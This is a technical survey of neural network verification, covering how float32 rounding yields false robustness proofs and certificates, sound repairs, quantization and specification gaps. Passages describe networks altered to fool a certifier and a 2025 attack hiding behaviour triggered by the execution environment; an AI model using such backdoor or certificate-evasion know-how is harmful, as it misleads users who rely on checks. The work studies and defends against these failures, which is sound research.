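Float32 numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so near 1,000,000 they are 0.0625 apart. A computer that adds 0.02 to 1,000,000 has to round the result back to 1,000,000:

```
exact:                (1,000,000 + 0.02) − 1,000,000 = 0.02
float32:              (1,000,000 + 0.02) − 1,000,000 = 0
float32, reordered:   (1,000,000 − 1,000,000) + 0.02 = 0.02
```

The error is tiny compared with a million, but here it is as large as the answer. Adding the same three numbers in another order avoids it.

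*TAO* (2025) sets out the usual way to bound such errors, which assumes that each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. For float32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If a program adds n numbers one after another, the total error is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values. For the three numbers above, this bound is about 0.24, although the exact sum is only 0.02. The bound depends on the size of the terms, not the result, so rounding does the most harm when large terms nearly cancel.

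Rounding does not affect the example network N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its hidden values are x, −x or 0, and its last step adds 0 to one of them, so nothing needs rounding. A variant that adds 1,000,000 to the output and then subtracts it again is still N in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it can only return multiples of 0.0625, and at x = 0.98 it returns 1. A proof that the output stays below 0.99 for every x between −0.98 and 0.98 would be correct for N, and a sound checker could accept it, but the running program would exceed that bound at x = 0.98.

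The Imandra checker and the Dafny certifier use exact fractions to avoid rounding in their own calculations, but neither accounts for rounding in the network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. TorchLean has a precise model of float32, but its theorem about bounds concerns real numbers.

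### The first false proofs

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show that this gap leads to false proofs of robustness. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which should be able to settle any robustness claim given enough time. MIPVerify turns the claim into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to the solver Gurobi.

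Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks, one on MNIST digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs. For each network, they took 32 images and adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove the classification robust. They then searched within the permitted distance of each adjusted image for another image that the network classified differently when it ran in PyTorch. PyTorch can compute a convolution in several ways, so they repeated the search for five of them.

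| How PyTorch computed the convolutions | False proofs, MNIST (of 32) | False proofs, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

They refuted MIPVerify in 82 of the 320 cases. They had moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary images. The Winograd method, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of the 82 refutations. The weights and the verifier's results were the same in every row, so whether a result held depended on which routine PyTorch called.

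The cause was visible in the networks' outputs. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by less than a millionth, the scores jumped irregularly, even though no ReLU switched phase. Near the boundary between two classes, such a jump is enough to change the answer.

CROWN did better on the same MNIST images. It proved 29 of the 32 originals robust but none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a claim with almost no margin. Loose bounds don't always prevent false claims, however. Jia and Rinard also designed a network for which CROWN's claim of robustness was false under all five PyTorch methods. Verifiers often merge consecutive layers whose ReLUs are always active into a single layer, which saves time and changes nothing in exact arithmetic. The running network doesn't merge them, so it rounds differently.

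### A bound on the exact output is not enough

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval contains the exact output but may not contain the deployed network's output. In the three-number sum, a verifier that subtracts first gets a very narrow interval containing 0.02, while a network that adds from left to right returns 0, which is outside that interval.

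The verifier could copy the order and precision of the network's arithmetic, but these often vary. Graphics cards split long sums among many processing units, and different hardware or software versions may split them differently. Some systems don't give the same result on every run. A verifier would then have to cover every order that might occur, which is much harder than covering one.

Murray cites a 2025 attack by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity that exploits this. Their networks contain hidden behaviour that the execution environment triggers without any special input, for example through its order of summation or its precision. Such a network could therefore pass tests on one machine and behave differently on another.

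### False certificates from a verified certifier

The Dafny certifier uses an upper bound, L, on how fast a margin can change. L is usually much larger than necessary, so Murray tested whether the excess is enough to offset the network's rounding errors, using the three networks on which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the certifier.

In the first test, the images could contain any float32 values and ε could be as small as necessary. Murray stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each network. The values of ε ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. They rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit floating point and fell below 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit.

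The second test was closer to normal use. It started from certified test images, used the standard values of ε, and allowed only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search found no false certificates. Rounding errors are tiny for these naturally trained networks, and most images pass the certifier's check by a comfortable margin. But the certifier does not check how large the rounding errors are, so it would give the same answers if they were large.

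In the last test, Murray altered the networks so that large internal values cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind, as in the three-number sum. The gap between the exact and computed outputs grew by a factor of about a million, while accuracy hardly changed. The MNIST network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
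|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Certificates refuted, original network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificates refuted, altered network | 24 | 204 | 370 |
| Share of certified images | 0.25% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST images for the altered network. Murray confirmed in exact arithmetic that every refuted certificate was wrong, and there may be more wrong certificates because the search can miss counterexamples. The altered networks use biases, which the Dafny proof doesn't formally cover, but biases don't affect L, so the rounding caused the error.

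At the standard values of ε, this result poses little risk to a user who trained the network. The risk is greater for someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the certifier to decide whether it is safe.

### Adding the rounding error to the required margin

No finite L is valid for the floating-point network. A Lipschitz bound requires the change in the output to shrink along with the change in the input, but rounding can keep the output change fixed. In the variant of N that adds and subtracts 1,000,000, the inputs 0.0312 and 0.0313 give outputs of 0 and 0.0625. Moving the inputs closer to the rounding point between them leaves these outputs the same, so the ratio of output change to input change grows without limit.

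Murray therefore keeps L for the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let m(x) be the exact margin of the winning class over a rival, and c(x) the margin between the scores that the network actually computes. Suppose that these differ by at most E_centre at the input x, and by at most E_ball at every input within ε of x. For any such input x′,

```
c(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball
      ≥ m(x) − ε·L − E_ball
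      ≥ c(x) − E_centre − ε·L − E_ball
```

The first step goes from the computed margin at x′ to the exact one, the second uses the Lipschitz bound, and the third goes back to the computed margin at x. If the last line is positive, the running network gives x′ the same class as x. The new test is therefore

```
certify x at ε  if  c(x) > ε·L + E_centre + E_ball  for every rival class
```

The remaining task is to compute the two error bounds. For each layer, the certifier calculates r, a limit on the length of the exact vector of values, and D, a limit on how far the computed vector can be from it. It starts with r = ‖x‖ + ε and D = 0, since the network receives its input without rounding. For a ReLU layer with weights W, biases b and n inputs,

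```
new r = ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖
new D = ‖W‖·D + κ·‖|W|‖·(r + D) + u·‖b‖ + (a tiny term for underflow)
```

Here κ is about (n + 1)·u. The first term of the new D is the error from earlier layers, which this layer may magnify. The rest is new error from the layer's own arithmetic. The matrix |W|, which is W with every minus sign removed, appears because products with opposite signs can cancel while their rounding errors may not.

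The last layer uses a similar formula for the difference between two scores. Starting from ‖x‖ + ε gives E_ball, and starting from ‖x‖ alone gives E_centre. The error model fails if a number becomes too large for the format, so the certifier also uses r and D to check at each layer that this can't happen anywhere within ε of x.

The two-class version of the example network had L = 2 and a margin of 0.5 at x = 0.5. For ε = 0.2, the two error bounds add up to about 0.0000007, so the margin must exceed 0.4000007 instead of 0.4, and the output still passes. The largest ε that the test can certify drops from just under 0.25 to about 0.2499996, although this network doesn't round at all. If its hidden values were around a million, the term in r alone would make each error bound about 0.36. The test would then reject the output, because the two bounds together would far exceed the 0.1 difference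 between the margin and 0.4.

Because of the same effect, the new certifier certifies nothing on the altered networks at the standard values of ε, which protects users from those networks. The certifier also rejects every false certificate from the first test.

### What the repair costs

Murray measured how many certificates the stricter test loses. Besides the three image networks, the experiments included a classifier for particle-physics data (HIGGS) and two for handwritten characters (EMNIST), one with 62 classes and the other with 47.

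| Network | ε | Certified, rounding ignored | Certified, rounding included | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

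The loss is modest except on CIFAR-10, where the certifier loses more than half of its certificates. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses little more than one percentage point, so network size isn't the reason. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while the margin needed without rounding grows with ε, so rounding matters more when the vector is long relative to ε. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and are certified at a small ε, so the starting length is about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST network.

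The last column uses measurements that a developer can make before deployment. The certifier runs the network on x a second time in 64-bit floating point, where rounding errors are far smaller. The distance between the outputs of the two runs, plus a small allowance for error in the second, replaces the worst-case value of D at x. The second run also measures the lengths of the vectors inside the network. Adding the most that a change of ε could contribute to these lengths gives a smaller r for the whole region. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that are both certified and correctly classified falls from 35.95% to 16.96% under the basic test, and the measurements raise it to 27.52%.

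The loss also grew with width, from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points on HIGGS networks with 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer. With the measurements, it never exceeded 1.4 points. In 16-bit floating point, the method certified nothing on any network.

### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, also accounts for the network's rounding. Its graphics-card version, GPUPoly, propagates linear bounds much as CROWN does, and widens them a little at each multiplication. In its standard 32-bit mode, GPUPoly proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks, because its own rounding made the bounds too wide. Murray therefore built a version that analyses the network in 64-bit arithmetic and accounts for float32 rounding only in multiplications. This version isn't sound for float32, but its errors favour GPUPoly.

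The table gives the share of images that each program certified and the network classified correctly. The columns for Murray's certifier include the measurements that account for rounding.

| Network | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, float32 (generous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
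| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

GPUPoly had the easier task, since the box it certified lies inside the round region Murray used. On CIFAR-10, it does better than Murray before rounding error is counted, but counting that error removes over nine tenths of GPUPoly's result. The main reason is that GPUPoly adds the error to every product in the analysis, so the error builds up through both the depth and the width of the network, while Murray adds a single amount to the final margin.

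The Lipschitz method was also faster. It certified an image in 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, while the generous GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on an A10 graphics card. The laptop times exclude a calculation that the certifier does once for each image network, which took 5 to 91 seconds.

However, all five networks in the comparison were trained for Lipschitz certification. The method can fail completely on ordinary networks, so the comparison is little guide to how the two tools would perform on them.

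### What Rocq checks, and what AI wrote

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, including the error bounds, the overflow checks, the new test and the faster method for computing norms. The proofs build on LAProof, a library about rounding in linear algebra. They add ten axioms, which state that the operator norm exists and has nine standard properties, and use some axioms from Rocq's own library.

The results come from a separate program, about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. On the three original image networks, its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny certifier's results, which is good evidence for that part. The floating-point part has no verified program to compare with, so the evidence for it is Murray's audit of the code and the counterexamples it rejected. The Python program handles a network much closer to the real one than the Dafny certifier's idealised network, but it lacks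 the certifier's verification. Generating the program from the Rocq proofs would combine the two advantages, and Murray leaves this for later.

Murray developed the main ideas in discussion with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and used them to write the Rocq proofs, the Python certifier, much of the experimental code and drafts of the paper. This adds little risk to the proofs, because Rocq's kernel checks each step in the same way whoever wrote it. A person only has to check that the definitions, axioms and final theorems express what is intended, and Murray reports auditing these. No kernel checks the 2,000 lines of Python, so any concern about AI-written software applies to them rather than to the much longer Rocq proofs.

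The theorem's error bound holds for any order of addition, although the Rocq version covers only one. The theory assumes that the hardware rounds each operation to the nearest available number and handles extremely small numbers in the standard way. TensorFlow replaces such numbers with zero in float32, so Murray ran the experiments with a plain, single-threaded program instead. Murray also worked out on paper, but not in Rocq, how to extend the theory to TensorFlow's behaviour. The theory doesn't yet cover operations that hardware fuses, special-purpose graphics-card routines, or activation functions that round, such as tanh.

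### Building rounding into the query

Jia and Rinard reject the seemingly simpler fix of verifying for a slightly larger ε than necessary, such as proving robustness at 0.1 but claiming it only at 0.09999. They argue that nothing guarantees this margin is large enough, and that a network's designer can scale the scores and their errors at will.

In *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) include rounding in the verification problem. Their tool, FMIPVerify, replaces each floating-point operation with an interval of real numbers that contains its possible results, then uses a MILP to search for a violation. According to Murray, they tested it on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and on networks about a tenth the size of those in the Lipschitz experiments. The MILP solver must also be correct, but these solvers usually round too. Exact solvers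 exist, but Jia and Rinard doubt that they would be fast enough.

Marabou's certificates could use the same idea. In the variant of N that adds and subtracts 1,000,000, rounding changes the output by at most 0.03125. A query could replace y = h₁ + h₂ with y = h₁ + h₂ + e, where e lies between −0.03125 and 0.03125. For the claim y < 1.5, the largest value in each leaf would rise from −0.5 to −0.46875, which is still negative. The Imandra checker would need no changes, because its theorem holds for any equations and bounds. But it would assume the limit on e, which would need a separate proof.

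### Fixing the program or the number format

If every sum runs in a fixed order, the network becomes one definite function that a verifier can analyse. Fixing the order removes the variation between machines but not the rounding, and it may rule out the fastest routines. It also requires a precise description of the program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, doesn't contain one.

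One approach is to verify the network as a C program, using general tools for finding software bugs. These tools can model each rounding step and so catch errors that proofs over real numbers miss. For example, the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases in real arithmetic as x rises, but in float32 it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. The tools are far from ready for whole networks, though. On 912 test programs with known answers, eight leading tools gave the right answer 11% of the time on average and a wrong one 3% of the time, and they rarely handled more than one layer.

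Quantized networks can also avoid this mismatch. They store numbers as small integers, often 8 bits long, and a computer can add integers in any order without error as long as the total fits. Jia and Rinard describe a related method that keeps floating-point hardware. For example, if every exact result is a multiple of 0.25 and the hardware's error is always below 0.125, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. A verifier and a network that both follow such a rule compute the same function.

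Quantization often leaves some arithmetic in floating point. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) describes a common scheme that quantizes the weights and the values passed between layers but not the biases or the weighted sums.

Quantization also changes the network, so a certificate for the original doesn't apply to the quantized version. With a step of 0.1 and a range that ends at 24.5, for instance, 3.75 becomes 3.8 and 30 becomes 24.5. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found that an 8-bit version of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network could send an aircraft more than 13 miles from the path the original would have chosen.

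Verifying the quantized network directly is possible but slow. Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate its exact integer behaviour into an MILP in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. The solver has many more cases to handle because an 8-bit ReLU has 2⁸ linear pieces instead of the usual two.

Researchers have disagreed about whether verifying quantized networks is also harder in theory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that it is PSPACE-hard when requirements can refer to individual bits. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is a larger class of problems than NP. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute this result to the richer language for requirements, not to quantization. They prove that verifying a network already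 stored in a fixed number format is NP-complete, the same as for exact arithmetic. Current tools may therefore be slow more because of their methods than because of any basic obstacle.

One can also prove a property of the original network and then bound how far the quantized network's output can differ from the original's. If N never exceeds 1 and its quantized version differs by at most 0.2, the quantized output stays below 1.5. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes such bounds by tracking how errors in different neurons depend on one another. On the ACAS Xu networks, the paper's simpler method was nearly 300 times faster on average than an earlier method based on linear bounds. A slower version gave error ranges 70% to 85% narrower than the earlier method's for small input regions, but the earlier method was more precise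 on larger regions.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the difference between the quantized network and the original at run time. Their system calculates in advance the highest confidence the quantized network can have on an input that the original would classify differently. When the quantized network's confidence is no higher than that, the system tries a more precise version. The final answers always match the original's, and the system uses 3.8 times less computation on average. However, both methods treat the original as a network of real numbers, so they connect the integer program to the idealised network in the proofs, not to its float32 version.

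## When the checked statement is not the intended property

Suppose that a network runs in exactly the arithmetic that a proof assumes. An accepted certificate can still fail to establish what its user wanted, because people and programs restate the requirement several times before it reaches a checker. For a car with a neural controller, the successive statements might be:

```
1  The car stays on the road.
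2  A rule for the controller, in metres.
3  The same rule for the numbers that the network receives.
4  A query file and a network file.
5  Equations, bounds and ReLU constraints.
6  A certificate.
```

The soundness theorem for the Imandra checker links only the last two. If an earlier step contains a mistake, the checker can work correctly and still accept a proof of the wrong statement.

### Bounds that the verifier supplies

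Take the example network on the region from −1 to 0.5, with the claim y < 0.9. The claim is false, because N(−1) = 1. The violation is y ≥ 0.9, and the correct bounds on the hidden values include h₁ ≤ 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 1. Now suppose that the program that builds the query forgets to swap the ends of an interval when it multiplies by −1. It takes −0.5 as the upper limit of −x and writes h₂ ≤ 0. With w = (0, 0, 1), the checker computes

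```
h1 + h2 − y ≤ 0.5 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.4
```

and accepts the certificate. This is the right decision, since no values satisfy the constraints it received. The real violation at x = −1 has h₂ = 1, which the false bound excludes. With the correct bound the total would be 0.6, and the checker would reject the vector.

In the procedure Desmartin and colleagues describe, the user supplies a network and constraints on its inputs and outputs. The verification algorithm then introduces the hidden variables, writes the equations, and computes the remaining bounds by passing the input bounds forward through the network. In the example, the user's claim fixes three of the twelve bounds, two for x and one for y. The verifier, whose errors the certificate was meant to expose, supplies the other nine.

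Some mistakes in this step are harmless. If the program drops an equation or makes a bound too wide, the query allows extra solutions, and at worst a true claim goes unproved. The dangerous mistakes exclude behavior the network really has, as with the shrunken bounds that Zhou and colleagues planted in two verifiers.

Until checkers derive these bounds themselves, a user can run the network on some inputs and test whether every hidden value lies within the query's bounds. Running N at x = −1 would show that the bound on h₂ is false, but such a test might miss a smaller error.

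### Mistakes in writing the requirement

A query describes a violation, so someone has to negate the requirement, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose a digit classifier should keep an image in class 3. A violation is an image on which *at least one* of the nine other classes ties or outscores class 3, so the query needs one assertion with nine alternatives joined by "or". If the query used nine separate assertions instead, a solution would have to satisfy all of them at once, so it would be an image on which *every* other class ties or outscores class 3. An answer of UNSAT would then prove only that class 3 outscores at least one other class on each image the query covers.

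A reader may not notice that the checked statement differs from the intended property, because the statement can be very long. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the robustness query for one image can take a couple of thousand lines in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, although the requirement fits on one line of mathematics.

A query can also be UNSAT because its input region is empty. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a claim holds if the output condition is true for every input that meets the input condition. If no input meets that condition, the claim holds whatever the network computes. Suppose that someone swaps the limits in the example and writes x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ −1. The query then "proves" y < 0.9, and would equally prove y < −100. In the polynomial form of Farkas' lemma, the two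 bounds on x are contradictory without any help from the network's equations:

```
(−1 − x) + (x − 0.5) = −1.5
```

Contradictions are harder to see when the constraints come from different places. One line might restrict a position input to between 2 and 3 metres, while another restricts every network input to between 0 and 1. A simple safeguard is to delete the output constraint and run the query again. The answer should be SAT, and a single permitted input is enough to confirm it. This test detects an empty input region, but it doesn't detect a non-empty region that differs from the intended one.

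An input region that is too large can prevent a proof of a true claim, but any claim proved over it also holds for the intended inputs it contains. When a yes-or-no input is encoded as 0 or 1, for example, a query often allows every number in between, because listing the separate values for many such inputs would make verification much slower. The verifier may then find a violation at 0.97, a value that has no meaning in the application.

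### What the query and network files mean

Even a carefully written query needs an agreed meaning. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the new version of the query language, with these changes:

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | No formal definition, so tools accept incompatible variants | A formal grammar |
| Parts of an input | Numbered names such as X0 and X1 | A declared shape and positions such as X[0,2] |
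| Type of number | Not stated | Declared for every variable |
| Several networks | Users first merge them into one file | Separate declarations, including two copies of one network |
| Meaning of a query | No formal definition | Some input makes every assertion true |

A query can declare its numbers as a type such as float32, or as the special type `real`, which permits a verifier to ignore rounding. Many verifiers already ignore rounding, but the type now records that the query's author agreed to this.

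Declaring networks separately avoids merging them into a file that nobody deploys. It also makes it easier to compare two runs of the same network, for example to check that its output never falls when an input rises.

The meaning of a query still depends on the network, which is stored in a separate ONNX file. ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no exact mathematical definition of what each operation computes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* quotes the documentation's entire definition of convolution: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Some other entries refer the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but it had not announced a release date by the time of Roy and colleagues' paper.

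Roy and colleagues work around this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything a network format has to supply, including the available number types, a way to name values inside a network, rules for arithmetic and comparison, and the mathematical function that each file represents. The definition of VNN-LIB refers to that function without specifying how to calculate it. A new release of ONNX therefore needs a new network theory, but the query language can stay the same. The team checked that the definitions fit together by writing them in the proof assistant Agda.

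VNN-LIB 2.0 specifies how a query uses a network's function, but leaves the definition of that function for a given ONNX file to the network theory. This matters for errors like auto_LiRPA's false bounds for average pooling, because developers would need an exact definition of pooling to prove that their tool handles it correctly.

The new types also can't catch every mix-up. A tool matches the inputs in a query to those in the ONNX file by their order. If a controller took a current and a previous sensor reading as two separate inputs of the same type and shape, a query that listed them in the wrong order would pass every type check. The ONNX file is often converted from another format, and nobody has proved these conversions correct. TorchLean avoids the conversion by running and analysing one shared graph, but only for networks that users define in TorchLean.

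### From a network property to a safe system

The owner of a car wants it to stay on the road, which is not a property of a network alone. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* uses the following rule to connect the two, where ψ is a property of the controller:

```
if    ψ(N)
and   for every function f, if ψ(f) then the system is safe with controller f
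then  the system is safe with controller N
```

A neural network verifier proves ψ(N), meaning that the network N satisfies ψ. People prove the general statement about f in a proof assistant, using a model of the car and its surroundings, without having to represent the network's weights there. The Vehicle language lets them write ψ once and use it in both proofs.

The main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The road is 6 metres wide, so its edges are 3 metres from the centre. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1 and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The controller receives the current reading s₁ and the previous reading s₀, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The property ψ is:

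```
if    −3.25 ≤ s0 ≤ 3.25  and  −3.25 ≤ s1 ≤ 3.25
then  −1.25 < c + 2·s1 − s0 < 1.25
```

A short calculation shows where these numbers come from. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the car's previous, current and next positions. The car's next move equals its last move, p₁ − p₀, plus the controller's change c and the change in the wind, d. Each reading is the true position plus an error, so s₀ = p₀ + e₀ and s₁ = p₁ + e₁. By ψ, c equals s₀ − 2s₁ + r for some r between −1.25 and 1.25. Substituting these values gives

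```
p2 = 2·p1 − p0 + c + d
   = e0 − 2·e1 + r + d
```

The positions cancel, so the size of p₂ is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, and the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25 of the centre, so ψ applies again. By induction, a car that starts in a safe state stays on the road for the whole journey, however long it lasts. Tools that analyse the network and the car together, step by step, rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

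The proof about the car also tests whether ψ is the right property. Suppose someone swapped the two readings and wrote c + 2·s₀ − s₁. A network could satisfy that formula and its certificate would pass, but the proof about the car would fail because the positions would no longer cancel. A checker that examines only the network could not find this error.

The proof doesn't establish whether the model describes a real car. The model gives the car's position only at separate time steps, a simplification acknowledged in the paper. The calculation also leaves no margin within the 3 metres. If the sensor error could reach 0.3, the calculated limit would become 3.15 metres and the theorem would no longer apply.

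### Metres and network inputs

As is common in machine learning, the software rescales each reading before passing it to the controller. Here it uses x = (s + 4)/8, which turns readings from −4 to 4 metres into numbers from 0 to 1. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about such numbers with proofs about the quantities people understand. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) makes this connection a separate step in the proof, between the property of the network and the property of the surrounding program.

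For the car, the limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Rewriting the rest of ψ for the rescaled readings x₀ and x₁ gives two violations, and Vehicle produces a Marabou query for each:

```
c + 16·x1 − 8·x0 ≥ 5.25
c + 16·x1 − 8·x0 ≤ 2.75
```

Few people would recognise these lines as a rule about staying on the road. In Vehicle, the user writes the requirement in metres, together with the rescaling formula, and the compiler does the conversion. Daggitt and colleagues explain that without such a tool, people usually write the requirement three times, for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and judge informally that the versions agree.

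If an update changes the rescaling, the certificate remains valid for the network, but its meaning changes. Suppose the new software uses (s + 5)/10. A reading of 3.25 metres now enters the network as 0.825, the value that the old formula gave for 2.6 metres. Even a network that computed exactly s₀ − 2s₁ under the old scale would now break ψ. With a current reading of 3.25 and a previous one of −3.25, it would return −7.8, so c + 2s₁ − s₀ would be 1.95.

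The rescaling step is easy to leave out. The 2024 listing of the car's requirement includes it, but the corresponding 2026 listing passes the readings straight to the controller. The omission is probably a simplification for readers, but the requirement would be wrong for a network trained on inputs between 0 and 1.

The verifier's language also limits what users can require. Komendantskaya describes an autonomous car that follows another and must keep a distance greater than v²/(2B), where v is the relative speed and B is the braking strength. The v² makes this condition non-linear, and Marabou accepts only linear constraints. Vehicle reports an error in such cases, and its developers have worked on explaining which part of a long specification caused it. The user then needs a different solver or a linear approximation that covers every case the original condition covers.

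### How the verdict enters the proof assistant

When Marabou reports that ψ(N) holds, Vehicle exports the result in a form that depends on the proof assistant:

| Proof assistant | How the network appears | How the verdict appears |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | A function with no visible definition | An axiom |
| Imandra | A function with no visible definition | An axiom |
| Isabelle/HOL | A parameter of a locale, a named set of assumptions | An assumption of that locale |
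| Agda | A function assumed to exist | A call to Vehicle, which looks up the stored result |

In every case the proof assistant assumes ψ(N) without checking it. The Agda version does check that the network file hasn't changed, by computing a hash (a short code derived from the file's contents) and comparing it with the one Vehicle recorded. If someone retrains the network, the old result can no longer be used. But the comparison shows only that Marabou's result is for the same file, not that the result is correct.

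The proof assistant's logic can remain consistent even when a verdict is false. The axiom concerns an unspecified function, and as long as some function satisfies ψ, the theorem is true of that function, though it doesn't apply to the network in the car. In the crosswind example, c = s₀ − 2s₁ satisfies ψ. If no function could satisfy ψ, the axiom would be contradictory and anyone could use it to prove anything.

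Isabelle's locales make the dependence easiest to see, because the assumption is part of the locale in which users prove the theorem. If someone later supplies a concrete network and a proof of ψ for it, perhaps from an imported certificate, Isabelle can turn the existing theorems into theorems about that network.

Users also have to trust Vehicle. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that its method of producing queries preserves the meaning of a specification, but they did not formalise the export to proof assistants. The compiler is a separate Haskell program, and the part that connects it to training tools and verifiers has about 60,000 lines. The developers consider a difference in meaning unlikely because the exported language is small, which is a fair argument about the language but gives less assurance about the code.

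### Safe outputs can still be useless

The largest case study in the 2026 Vehicle paper is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The team proved in Rocq that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. The corresponding network property is that no dose is negative and that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays within the limit.

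A network that always returned zero would satisfy both conditions and never cause an overdose, but it would also never treat an infection. The property leaves the choice of a good dose to training. Komendantskaya's car-following example has a similar gap. It requires the controller to brake with at least strength B whenever the car is at a safe distance, so a compliant controller never simply follows the car in front. Komendantskaya presents it as a toy example, and the requirement does prevent a collision.

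A short description of the drug guarantee could also easily omit its conditions. The specification covers only patients with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees, ages from 18 to 89 and weights up to 100 kilograms, so it excludes a patient with a fever of 40.5, who may well need an antibiotic. The proof treats the body as a single volume of blood and assumes that the device waits for one dose to reach its peak before giving the next.

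The team showed that the property was achievable by training a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons to satisfy it and verifying that network with Marabou. Establishing whether the network chooses good doses would require medical evidence.

### A small region around a test image

For many networks, nobody knows how to write a requirement as informative as ψ. No formula decides whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, for example, so researchers usually check local robustness instead. Local robustness only requires the network's label to stay the same when the input changes slightly. The label itself can be wrong, which is why the Dafny program could certify CIFAR-10 images that the network had misclassified.

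A correct label at the centre doesn't guarantee correct labels throughout the region. Take the two-class version of the example network, which chooses the first class when x is positive. At x = 0.5, the Lipschitz test certifies the output for ε = 0.24, so every input from 0.26 to 0.74 gets the first class. If only values above 0.3 should get the first class, the network is right at 0.5 but wrong between 0.26 and 0.3, even though the certificate is valid for the whole region.

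The other limitation is that the specification covers only the surroundings of a finite set of examples. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, called the specification the main weakness of robustness verification for this reason. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) describes the practice as using data as the specification and compares the result to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely. A new image can lie outside every certified region even if a verifier has certified the surroundings of all the training images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) adds that these regions may contain no test images.

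Shifting a black stroke in a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white, a change of 1 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. A region with ε = 0.1 around the original image therefore excludes the shifted one, although a person would see the same digit in both.

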